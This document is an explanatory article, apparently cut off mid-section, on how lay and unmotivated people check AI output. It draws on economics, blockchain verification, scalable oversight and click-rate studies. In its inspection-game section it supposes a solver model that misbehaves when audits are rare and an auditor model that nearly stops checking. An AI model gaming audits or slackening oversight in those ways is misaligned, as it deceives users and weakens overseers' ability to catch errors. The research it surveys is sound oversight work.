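# Oversight of AI when the people who check it are unmotivated laypeople

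## Who checks an AI's work, and what does checking cost?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person, called the verifier or checker, examines what an AI system has produced or proposes to do and decides whether to accept it. Some checkers are specialists in the subject. A great many are lay checkers, who have no training in it and often have little time for the job and nothing to gain from doing it well. Companies, employers and researchers still rely on them. Whether they should depends on what people do when checking is tedious and nobody is watching, which is a question for economics and usability research as well as computer science.

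Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her father can take a common painkiller with his blood pressure tablets. The answer is four paragraphs long and cites five sources, and the pharmacy closes in three minutes. If she accepts the answer, she can buy the painkiller right away. To check it, she would have to open each source, find the relevant passage, read enough around it to understand it, and compare it with the wording of the answer. She would also want to know whether the sources are any good and whether the answer leaves out something that matters for a man of his age.

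Three minutes is probably too short for the woman to check five claims. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed 162 people in the US as they judged short AI answers about popular-science articles. The participants came from Prolific, a website where researchers hire people for online studies, and about 30% of the answers they saw were wrong. They took 46 seconds on average to reach a correct judgment when they had the whole article to search, and 33 seconds when three relevant passages were already picked out. At 46 seconds each, five claims would take nearly four minutes, and the woman would need longer because she has five documents to open, while the participants could check five answers against one article. At 33 seconds each, five claims would take just under three minutes. An output's verification cost is the time, effort and money it takes to find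 out whether the output is right, and in her case the chatbot's maker bears none of it.

### Skill, effort and incentive

A check like hers can fail for three reasons. The first is a lack of skill. She might read all five sources and still not know whether the answer is right, because the crucial one is a table of drug interactions she can't understand. The second is a lack of effort, meaning how much of the available checking a person actually does. She might be able to follow the sources but not open them, because she is in a hurry or because the links are hidden behind tiny numbers. The third is that some checkers have no reason to look. A call-centre worker who pastes the same answer into a reply to a customer will probably never hear whether it was right, and earns the same either way. In all three cases an observer sees only that a wrong answer went through, and researchers call all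 of them overreliance.

Effort and incentive are different, though they are easy to confuse because people with nothing at stake seldom try hard. The woman may not check the AI's work even though she has as strong a reason to as anyone.

Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. One respondent who does not check explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Some said that nothing they use AI for is important enough to check. Another wanted instruction, writing, "I would like to know how they want us to double check." About 11% of those who answered the question on checking said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which is sensible but doesn't catch errors that look right. In another survey, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), respondents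 on average rated both the time checking takes and their uncertainty about how to check near the middle of the scale, so neither was clearly the bigger complaint.

A remedy for one cause of poor checking does little for the others. Training builds skill, interface design reduces the effort of checking, and incentives, such as a bonus for each error caught, give people a reason to look. A bonus won't teach a worker to read a table of drug interactions. If she learns to read one in a pharmacology course, she still won't slow down if her pay is the same whatever she approves.

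Mazes are a good way to test how effort affects checking, because nearly everyone can trace a path through one and skill matters little. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) describes experiments in which Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had Prolific workers solve mazes with the help of an AI whose proposed exit could be wrong. Turn-by-turn directions did not reduce overreliance, because following them was as much work as solving the maze. A coloured path that showed where the AI's route ran through a wall reduced it, especially on the hardest mazes. A bonus for correct solutions also reduced overreliance in a separate experiment.

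Reviewers can also put in less effort over time without losing skill. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a post by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding AI that asked permission to run commands. One request in each session was plainly dangerous. Testers blocked about 17% of these early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. They would not have forgotten what a dangerous command looks like within one session, so the drop probably reflects less effort. But fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the early rate was also very low.

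Skill is harder to isolate, because people who skim make the same mistakes as people who read without understanding. Irons and colleagues excluded responses when someone in the full-text group never opened the article, or when any participant finished an article in under 30 seconds. About 14% of the full-text group's remaining judgments were still wrong. Participants overall did worse on answers that were lists or summaries than on single facts such as a location.

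*Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) named lack of motivation as a likely reason why people overlook errors in AI summaries, separate from their knowing less than experts. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues and published by the UK's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention and limited expertise among five separate bottlenecks in human supervision, but not lack of motivation. That seems a gap, since a supervisor with ample attention and expertise can still approve work without checking it carefully.

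### The people who check

Users are by far the largest group of people who check an AI's work, and nobody pays them for it. They are usually laypeople, because people ask an AI about things they do not already know.

Paid raters compare or grade AI answers for the companies that train the models. Some are members of the public, but demand for specialists is growing fast. Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, describe lawyers, doctors and PhDs who grade answers under contract. They report that one recruiter, Handshake, earns nearly $1 billion in annualized revenue from such work, up from $550 million.

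Some employees work with AI agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages as well as answer questions. Many agents ask the user for permission before taking a step. These users usually know the subject, so if their checking falls short, lack of skill is not the most likely reason. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent approve 97% of such requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

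The last group, judges in oversight experiments, read arguments from AI systems and decide which answer is right. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited their judges on Prolific and gave them topics in science and technology that few people know. To get judges to read the arguments, some experimenters set conditions that no ordinary chatbot user faces. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), participants had to stay on each turn of the argument for a minimum time and mark it as read before they could give a verdict, and a correct verdict earned them 50 cents on top of pay worth $18 an hour.

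Laypeople are popular with researchers and companies largely because they are cheap. Prolific recommends paying US participants $12 an hour, and *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study with mock jurors, reports a platform fee of one third, which brings the cost to $16. Specialists cost several times as much. Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to AI companies, states an average of $86 an hour on its website, according to Fortune (2026). Its job posting *Expert Model Trainer*, which invites doctors, lawyers and PhDs among others, offers $50 to $140. Mercor's guide to pay, *Economics*, gives a range of $12 to over $200 for AI trainers, so the lowest-paid earn the same rate that Prolific recommends for its participants.

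Checking ten thousand answers at 46 seconds each costs about $2,000 at the lay rate and about $11,000 at Mercor's average rate, before any markup by Mercor. An expert might work faster, or might take longer because she notices more. The lay figure also leaves out the cost of missed errors, which could easily exceed the saving for questions about drugs.

### How ratings train a model

A rater's judgment affects much more than the answer in front of her, because AI companies train models on such judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes this method, known as RLHF, in three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow a user's questions. Next, they collect human preferences, typically by showing a rater two answers to the same question and recording which one she prefers. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model,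 to predict what people will like. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) summarizes the standard version, in which the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂). Here r₁ and r₂ are the reward model's scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. If attentive raters would choose the better answer 88% of the time, but half of all choices are random clicks, the better answer wins only 69% of comparisons, and the reward model learns a lead of about 0.8 instead of 2.

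Random clicks favour neither answer, but Lambert warns that many raters share biases towards longer answers, certain kinds of formatting and flattery, and these can pass into the finished model. Preferring an answer also doesn't mean the answer is true, since it is often just the better of the two and both may be wrong.

### Supervising systems that know more than the checker

RLHF depends on raters who can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers AI systems that do research on AI safety, where many tasks have no clear test of success. It argues that direct training on human feedback is not sufficient there because approval does not show that the work is correct. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable AI systems. The usual approach is to have AI systems do part of the checking, so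 that the judge faces an easier question than the original.

Debate does this by setting two AI systems against each other. In the version that Carro and colleagues used, one copy of a model defended a true statement and another defended a false one. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, and then the judge chose. (Some researchers also use "debate" for several models that talk and then vote; *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes the two, and in scalable oversight the judge decides.) The hope is that each side will point out the other's errors, so that the judge can follow the dispute instead of finding the errors herself. This relies on the premise that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one.

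Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which researchers assign a single AI an answer to argue for, which may be false, and the judge can question the AI before deciding. Someone alone with a chatbot is in much the same position, with one fluent adviser and no opponent. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges became more accurate after a debate but not after a consultancy. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that consultancy may look artificially weak when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

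### When checking is cheaper than producing

All these arrangements require that work take less effort to check than to do. This is clearly true of a sudoku. Filling one in may take an hour of trial and error, while checking it means seeing whether each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9 once. These 27 checks require no outside facts and no skill beyond counting.

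Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists tasks that are easier to check than to do, and tasks that are not. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Wei counts a website like Instagram as easy to check because any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely.

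The belief that checking a solution is easier than finding one owes much to computer science, where NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this supports only the claim that checking is easier than solving for problems that are easy to check, and that most real-world problems are outside that class. Other researchers reply that, in their experience, checking is much easier than solving almost everywhere in research and engineering. That may well be true of their own work, but an engineer who reviews a colleague's design has skill and a reason to care, so her experience is little guide to how hard the same check would be for a layperson.

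Preparation can make checking easier. Wei's examples are an answer key for a mathematics problem and a set of automatic tests for a program. Someone with skill does the work once, and almost anyone can then check each new answer in seconds.

A long report on a new question has no answer key to check it against. Suppose a town council asks an AI whether to open a second clinic and gets forty pages containing a hundred factual claims. All are right except the growth rate of the population over 65, which belongs to a different town with the same name. Every projection follows correctly from that figure, so a reader who checks the arithmetic finds no mistakes, and the recommendation looks as reasonable as the right one would have. The AI wrote the report in a few minutes. Checking all hundred claims at 46 seconds each would take about an hour and a quarter, and most claims in a planning report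 are harder to look up than a line in a popular-science article. A councillor who properly checks ten claims chosen at random has a one in ten chance of including the false one.

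## When is checking worth the effort?

A travel agent who works on commission asks an AI whether a customer needs a visa. Suppose the AI gets 2% of such questions wrong, and three minutes on the embassy's website would reveal half of those errors. If a wrong answer gets through, the agent loses a $20 commission. She gains from checking if

error rate × chance of catching the error × her own loss from the error > cost of checking.

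The left side is 2% × 50% × $20, or 20 cents. She earns about $12 an hour serving customers, so three minutes of checking would cost her 60 cents, and she does not check.

The customer, however, would lose a $1,000 holiday, so the same check is worth 2% × 50% × $1,000, or $10, to him. Society would gain far more from the check than it costs, but the person who decides whether to check bears almost none of the loss unless the law makes her liable.

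In this rule, skill is the chance of catching an error, and incentive is what the checker herself loses from a mistake. Training alone would not change the agent's decision, because even if she caught every error, a check would be worth only 40 cents to her. She would start checking if a mistake cost her more than $60, or if looking up the answer took less than a minute.

A more accurate AI makes each check less worthwhile. The agent's break-even error rate is 6%. If the AI is wrong 7% of the time, she checks and catches half of the errors, so 3.5% of her customers get a wrong answer. If an upgrade cuts the error rate to 5%, she stops checking, and 5% of her customers get a wrong answer. She is better off because she saves the time she spent checking, but her customers are worse off than they were with the less accurate AI.

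Once the error rate falls below about 0.12%, a check takes more effort than it is worth to the agent and the customer combined. Some customers will still miss their holidays, since an AI that answers a million such questions at that rate gives about 1,200 wrong answers. The agent's interest conflicts with the customer's when the error rate is between 0.12% and 6%.

The rule assumes that users know the error rate, but few do. It also leaves out false alarms, where checking leads a user to reject a correct answer. These make checking even less attractive.

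### The verifier's dilemma

Designers of cryptocurrencies faced the same problem before chatbots were common. A cryptocurrency records its transactions in a shared ledger called a blockchain. Computers called miners race to add the next block of transactions, and the winner earns new coins. Miners are also supposed to check each other's blocks, but nobody pays them for that. A miner who stops to check falls behind in the race, but skipping the check risks building on an invalid block and losing the reward. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) named this the verifier's dilemma.

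Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, calculated what a miner gains by not checking blocks. In one example, ten equally powerful miners work on Ethereum, a large blockchain, where a new block appears every 12 seconds and takes 3.18 seconds to check. If every block is valid and only one miner skips the checks, that miner earns about 22% more than its fair share. The gain was small at the block sizes Ethereum used at the time, but it grows as blocks get larger and take longer to check.

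Miners gain most from skipping checks when all or nearly all blocks are valid, so honest miners create the temptation to stop checking. *It Takes Two* (Zhao, Chen and Zhou, 2024) argues that verifiers on secure blockchains in general have too little reason to do costly checks when there are few or no cheaters. Users of an accurate AI are in a similar position.

By July 2015, when Bitcoin's rules were being upgraded, miners with roughly half of the network's computing power had stopped checking blocks fully, even though they had signalled that they would enforce the new rules. When a small miner produced an invalid block, they built on top of it. The invalid chain grew to six blocks, and several large miners lost over $50,000 worth of income. A week later, Wilcox (2015), in *SPV Mining reveals a problematic incentive issue*, told other Bitcoin developers that if verifying takes any effort,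 miners have an incentive not to do it, balanced by the risk of building on an invalid block.

Mining software doesn't get bored and is fully capable of the task, so the episode is good evidence that poor incentives alone can stop checking. It is weaker evidence about people, who may also skip checks for other reasons.

Paying people to check works only if the payment gives them a reason to look carefully. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) compares ways to pay checkers in TrueBit, a system that pays strangers to run computations. A fee for every check attracts checkers but gives them no reason to be careful. A bounty for every error found gives them a reason only if they expect to find errors. If the travel agent's AI were wrong once in a thousand answers, she would need a bounty of about $1,200 per error to make up for her time, because she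 would do about a thousand checks for each error she found. TrueBit's design combines a bounty with deliberate errors, about one per thousand tasks.

### When several people could check

*How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) points out that whether a miner gains from checking also depends on what the other miners do. In an office, too, a second check is worth less if a colleague will probably catch the error, so each person is tempted to leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding.

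Suppose every member of a team loses $100 if a wrong answer goes out, and the other numbers are the same as in the travel agent example. A person working alone would check, because the check is worth $1 to her and costs 60 cents. If she knows that a colleague has already checked and caught half of the errors, she skips her own check, because it is now worth only 50 cents.

Often the people who could check don't know whether anyone else has. With two people, in equilibrium each checks 80% of the time. Each then expects her colleague to catch 40% of errors, which makes her own check worth exactly the 60 cents it costs. Together they catch 64% of errors, compared with 50% for one person checking alone. With five people, each checks only 24% of the time and the team catches 47%. With ten, each checks 11% of the time and the team catches 43%, which is less than one person catches when she knows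 the job is hers.

This calculation assumes that people miss errors independently and that each person bears the full loss. If ten people shared a single $100 loss, none of them would check. Some people check out of conscience, but Teutsch and Reitwießner thought it unrealistic to count on even one such participant in a large public system.

### When the AI responds to checks

The discussion so far has assumed a constant error rate. But if developers train an AI on the results of checks, its error rate may depend on how often someone checks. Economists have long studied this situation between people, such as tax inspectors and taxpayers, as the inspection game. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to two AI models, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to have an answer examined.

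The solver can behave well or misbehave, for instance by giving a persuasive wrong answer when it should abstain. Agarwal and colleagues assume that the solver gains something extra by misbehaving, because training on human ratings can favour plausible answers. Here, "gain" and "incentive" mean that rewarding a behaviour in training makes it more likely. The model need not reason about the reward.

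Suppose the solver gains 1 by misbehaving. If an audit catches it, it ends up 5 worse off than if it had misbehaved undetected, and this difference is called the penalty gap. The auditor gains 10 for catching misbehaviour, loses 1 for every audit, and loses a further 2 for a false alarm, which in this model means auditing a good answer. The table sets the solver's normal reward to zero and lists the solver's payoff first and the auditor's second.

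| | Auditor checks | Auditor does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Solver behaves well | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Solver misbehaves | −4, 9 | 1, 0 |

No cell of this table is stable. If the solver behaves well and the auditor doesn't check, the solver can gain 1 by misbehaving. Once it misbehaves, the auditor can earn 9 by checking. If the solver is certain to be caught, it does better to behave well. The auditor then loses 3 on every audit and does better to stop, which returns both to the first case.

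The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which both sides vary what they do and neither can gain by changing its rate. The rates are

share of good behaviour = (reward for a catch − audit cost) / (reward for a catch + false-alarm cost) = (10 − 1) / (10 + 2) = 75%

share of answers audited = gain from misbehaving / penalty gap = 1 / 5 = 20%.

At a 20% audit rate, the solver's expected penalty for misbehaving is 20% × 5 = 1, which equals its gain from misbehaving. If the solver behaves well 75% of the time, the auditor's expected reward from an audit is 25% × 10 = 2.5. Its expected loss is also 2.5, made up of 75% × 2 = 1.5 for false alarms and 1 for the audit itself, so its net expected payoff is zero.

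If the developer doubles the penalty gap to 10, auditing falls to 10% and good behaviour stays at 75%. The harsher penalty would at first make the solver behave better, but audits would then catch less misbehaviour, and the auditor would cut back until misbehaviour was worthwhile again. The share of all answers that are both bad and unaudited rises from 20% to 22.5%.

To improve the solver's behaviour, the developer has to change the auditor's payoffs instead. Raising the reward for a catch from 10 to 22 increases good behaviour to 87.5% and leaves the audit rate at 20%. This effect is known in research on crime and inspection as the paradox of penalties, and Agarwal and colleagues don't present it as new.

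The basic game assumes that an audit always reveals the truth, which is a demanding assumption for a lay checker. Agarwal and colleagues also analyse unreliable verdicts, where deterrence depends on how much more often the checker rejects bad answers than good ones. If she rejects 70% of bad answers and 20% of good ones, the difference is 50 points, and she has to audit 40% of answers instead of 20% to deter misbehaviour. If she rejects 55% of bad answers and 40% of good ones, even auditing everything is not enough, because the expected extra penalty for misbehaving is 15% × 5 = 0.75, which is less than the gain of 1. A larger penalty could restore deterrence, but it would also increase the punishment for good answers that she wrongly rejects.

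The inspection game is a poor model of an ordinary chatbot user. Her checking has no noticeable effect on the model's behaviour, so she faces a fixed error rate and makes the same calculation as the travel agent. She also isn't paid for catching errors. Even people who play against each other may not settle at the equilibrium. In laboratory inspection games cited by Agarwal and colleagues, harsher penalties reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders responded to the penalties more than it predicts.

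Trained models may not settle at the equilibrium either, because training changes their behaviour a little at a time and both sides can circle the equilibrium without reaching it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose to keep changing the rewards during training. They tested this with two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, one as solver and one as auditor. The solver could write a program or decline, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug or decline. A controller chose among eight sets of rewards according to how well each had recently worked.

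When the solver was trained with changing rewards, wrong programs fell from 62% to 29% of all responses on held-out problems, compared with about 60% under each of two fixed sets of rewards. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often. On a separate benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards was wrong less often than one trained with fixed rewards, but it also solved fewer problems. Each result comes from a single training run, and programs are unusually easy to test.

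Under one of the fixed sets of rewards, the auditor almost stopped checking, and midway through training it declined to write a test 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues say this happened because the solver had improved, leaving too little for the auditor to find. That is probably only part of the explanation, because about 60% of that solver's responses to held-out problems were still wrong programs at the end of training. The auditor also lost two points for an unusable test but nothing for declining to test a faulty program, so declining was the safe choice. A clerk whose manager complains about delays but never learns of missed errors has much the same incentives.

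One of their proposals addresses this by having another judge examine a random share of the answers the auditor passed. The auditor would lose reward for any errors the judge found.

### Doing the work by hand

People at work can often do a task themselves instead of giving it to an AI. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses what share of her tasks to give to an AI and how much effort to put into checking its output. She finds more errors when she puts in more effort, but with diminishing returns. When she finds an error, she redoes the task.

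In this model, her payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks she delegates, so she delegates all of them if delegating one makes her better off and none if it makes her worse off. A small difference in ability can therefore switch her between delegating everything and delegating nothing.

In Huang and colleagues' illustrative example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, a difference of 14, so her ten-point advantage over the AI gains her 1.4 per task. For a fast worker, the effort of doing a task is only 1.0, so she prefers doing it herself to accepting the AI's output unchecked. Whether she prefers to delegate and check depends on her checking ability, which the example rates from 0 to 1. With an ability of 0.35 she does every task herself, but with 0.36 she delegates every task and checks the output, catching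 about 35% of the AI's errors, and her success rate falls only slightly, to 74.3%.

The damage is greater when a worker switches to delegating without any checks. Suppose the fast worker has a checking ability of only 0.1. While the AI succeeds at 65% of tasks, she works by hand and succeeds at 75%. Then her employer buys a better AI that succeeds at 70%. Her advantage over it is worth only 0.7 to her, less than the effort of doing the task, so she delegates everything, checks nothing, and her success rate drops to 70%. This is a rational choice for her, because the effort she saves is worth more to her than the successes she loses. But her employer has more at stake in each task, so it is worse off, and her work now falls below the standard it requires.

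Employers who can observe checking could pay for it. Huang and colleagues consider a bonus of 0.2 per unit of checking effort, where a unit costs the worker 1. With the original AI, the bonus raises the effort of the worker with an ability of 0.36 from about three quarters of the maximum to the maximum. Her success rate rises to 76%, slightly higher than when she works by hand, and her employer gains more than the bonus costs. The worker with an ability of 0.1 still doesn't check, because she would find too few errors to make it worthwhile. She needs training, or a task that is easier to check.

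Such a bonus also depends on measuring effort. A firm can record how long a document stays open, but a worker can leave it open while she does something else.

### Calculation or habit?

All these models treat skipping a check as a choice that benefits the checker. Huang and colleagues note that most empirical research instead explains weak oversight in psychological or organizational terms. People may trust a machine's answer more than the evidence warrants, or they may have approved so many good answers that they approve the next one without making a decision.

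Much of the familiar evidence could mean either that people are biased towards trusting AI or that they skip checks that aren't worth the effort. People check less when an AI is usually right, which could be a sensible response to a low error rate or a habit formed over a run of right answers. They also rely on AI more for harder tasks, even where it is less accurate. This could be a bias, or it could be because harder tasks usually take longer to check.

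Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit their model to real data using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-rays, but the exercise gives little reason to believe that the clinician was economizing on effort. They counted a reading as right if it matched expert labels on all 14 conditions. The clinician got 17 right alone and 15 with the AI's predictions, while the AI alone got 14. If the clinician was delegating, as the model assumes, these figures imply that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the differences amount to a few cases, and the recorded time per case was longer with the AI than without it. Huang and colleagues find a time saving only after subtracting an estimate of the time spent on the interface.

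A better test changes one term of the checking rule and holds the others fixed. If the travel agent stood to lose $200 instead of $20, a check would be worth $2 to her. She would then start checking if she had been calculating, but not if she had been approving answers out of habit. The maze experiments described earlier come close to this test, and their results support calculation, since both a bonus and an easier check reduced overreliance. Neither eliminated it, so habit may account for some of what was left.

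In Anthropic's study, paid testers blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They may have stopped paying attention, or they may have concluded from dozens of harmless requests that danger was rare. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling testers at the start how many dangerous requests to expect, and that these are as likely to come late as early. If blocking still fell, a change in beliefs about the danger could not explain it. Tiredness could, because it makes each check feel like more effort, so researchers would also need to give some testers a rest partway through.

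A person can also reason correctly from a wrong estimate of the AI's accuracy. If the fast worker with poor checking ability believes that the AI succeeds at 70% of tasks when it actually succeeds at 65%, she delegates everything without checking, and her success rate falls from 75% to 65%. Accurate information about the AI would be enough to get her to go back to doing the work herself, though an observer might call her behavior blind trust. Experimenters should therefore ask people how often they think the AI is wrong before concluding that their checking is irrational. If someone thinks the AI is wrong 30% of the time, could spot an error at a glance and would lose $200 by missing it, but still accepts every answer, habit is the better explanation, and a larger bonus is unlikely to help.

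## How often do people check when nothing asks them to?

The checking rule predicts that people will seldom check if errors are rare or have only minor consequences for them. Websites can record visitors' clicks, so researchers can count how often people open a source without being asked, and the rates are very low.

### References, AI summaries and chatbots

Wikipedia's rules require editors to support facts with reliable sources that readers can look up. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi, Redi and colleagues, 2020) measured how often readers of the English edition used these references over four weeks in spring 2019, leaving out editors and bots. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views. The rate was 0.56% on computers and 0.13% on mobile devices. In 1.4% of page views, readers rested the cursor on a footnote number long enough to see a preview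 of the source. Of the 24 million web addresses cited, 93% got no clicks.

Wikipedia is so large that its references still received more than 14 million clicks in a month, according to *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), a review of research on its readers. A reader who finds a mistake can also correct it for everyone else. But a chatbot's answer to a private question usually has only one reader, so nobody else will check it if she doesn't.

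Many Google results pages now include an AI Overview, an AI-written summary with links to its sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) reports on 900 US adults who let researchers track their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different searches, and 18% of these produced a summary. Users clicked on one of the summary's sources in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. This figure is approximate because Pew counted only the first three sources in each summary and had to rerun the searches in April, when some summaries may have changed.

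The same users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with a summary and 15% of visits without one. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Pew's data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the gap remained after they controlled for the wording of the search and differences between users.

A randomized experiment gives better evidence that the summaries themselves reduce clicks. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the US and used a browser extension to hide the summaries from some of them for two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who could not. Not all of the extra clicks were checks, since without a summary a user often has to open a page to get any answer.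 But users who open a page at least see the original wording, and they do so less often when they see a summary.

The evidence for chatbots is much thinner. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots but did not mention the references. The students used ChatGPT's references the most, with a click rate of about 12% and a hover rate of about 22%. They often agreed with an answer without looking at any source, and mostly rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5. People who have not been asked to judge accuracy probably click less often, though a study of 12 students can't show how much less.

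### Shared links and licence terms

People often don't check even what they pass on to others. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024), by S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues, analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of cases, the person who forwarded a link had not clicked on it. Some of these people may have read the article elsewhere first, but that is unlikely to explain most of the cases.

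Shoppers rarely read software licences, even though the terms bind them if they buy. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Some economists and judges have argued that a few careful readers are enough to protect everyone. They reason that a seller can't tell who reads the terms, so if enough buyers walk away from bad ones, it has to offer good ones to all. In one theoretical example, a third of buyers had to be informed for this to work. In an earlier version of their paper, Bakos and colleagues (2009) estimated what it would cost a software company to add one term that favours buyers, such as maintenance and support. They concluded that the company would do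 better to lose every buyer who reads the licence than to add the term. That would probably remain true even if ten times as many people read it. The same calculation applies to the hope that a few diligent users will keep AI companies careful on behalf of the rest. The problem may be worse for chatbots, because two users rarely get the same answer, so one user's check may not help the other.

Marotta-Wurgler found in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* that displaying a product's licence more prominently had little effect on how many shoppers read it. Shoppers who did read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms were more one-sided. Opening a licence takes one click, so the main obstacle is probably the work of reading and understanding it. If the same is true of an AI's sources, making the links larger and clearer will not get many more people to check them.

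### What a click rate measures

A reader who doesn't open a source may have a good reason. She may already know the answer and only want to confirm it, or she may trust Wikipedia because it has usually been right. She may have asked out of idle curiosity and not care much if the answer is wrong. She may also check in ways the researchers don't count, such as asking a friend.

Clicks can overstate checking too. Piccardi and colleagues compared short and long Wikipedia articles with similar topics and numbers of readers. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.68% of views of the short articles and 0.27% of views of the long ones. They also clicked on references more often in low-quality articles. The most likely explanation is that people open a reference when the article doesn't tell them what they want to know, so many of these clicks are searches for more information. References about births,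 deaths and marriages were especially popular, which also looks more like interest than doubt.

The evidence is mixed on whether people check more when a check is more useful. Software shoppers were slightly more likely to open the licences of small companies and of free software, where they had more reason to be suspicious. On Facebook, however, people were more likely to share political content unread if it was extreme or matched their own views. They may have been confident that it was true, or cared more about showing which side they were on.

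None of these studies compares how often people check wrong answers with how often they check right ones. If Google's users open a source for only 1% of summaries, but that 1% includes most of the summaries with serious errors, they are checking very efficiently. Such efficient checking seems unlikely, because many errors look as plausible as correct statements.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

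Computer security experts have long complained that users ignore their advice. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users are often right to ignore it, because the burden of following it outweighs the benefit. One of his examples is phishing, in which criminals copy a bank's or shop's website to steal passwords. Experts tell people to check web addresses carefully for signs of a fake, such as the numeral 1 in "paypa1.com".

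Herley puts the direct losses from phishing in the US at $60 million a year. Divided among 180 million adults online, that is 33 cents each. Even if the advice prevented every loss, someone on the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour should spend less than three minutes a year on it. If all 180 million people instead spent one minute a day reading addresses, and their time was worth twice the minimum wage, the cost would be

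180 million × $14.50 × 365/60 = $15.9 billion a year,

or about 265 times the losses. In practice the user's benefit may be smaller still, because banks refund most victims.

The same reasoning applies when the harm is lost time. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim needs ten hours to clear it up. The average user loses six minutes a year, or about one second a day, so a precaution that takes longer than that each day wastes more time than the attack does. Experts tend to describe what happens to victims, but very few users become victims in any one year.

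Herley's estimate puts an upper limit on the value of being more careful than people already are. If everyone stopped being careful, losses would rise, and criminals would probably send more phishing messages because more would succeed. The estimate is also an average, so it is a poor guide for someone with far more to lose than others.

The same calculation counts against telling people to check everything an AI produces. Someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day and spends 46 seconds checking each answer, the average time in the study of science articles described earlier, would spend about 93 hours a year checking, worth about $1,100 at $12 an hour. Many people probably lose less than that to wrong answers. If one question in fifty concerns their health or savings, checking only those answers would take under two hours a year.

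Herley weighs each piece of advice separately, but people usually have many rules to follow at once. In *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits to themselves and to the company, and that a company can expect only limited compliance. They call this limit the compliance budget, and argue that managers should plan its use as they would plan spending. According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a later presentation of the idea, the burden builds up from task to task, and perceived effort matters more than actual effort.

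If this is right, an employee may skip a worthwhile check because she has already used up her patience on trivial ones. A company that asks staff to verify every AI-written email might then get less careful checks of AI-written contracts. Interviews with 17 people can't show how large the budget is or how quickly it runs out, so the idea is more useful as a warning against imposing too many rules than as a way to predict behaviour.

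### How good checkers read

People who do check can still do it badly. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew (2019) watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates judge live websites. In one task, the participants compared a page about bullying from the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the US, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples.

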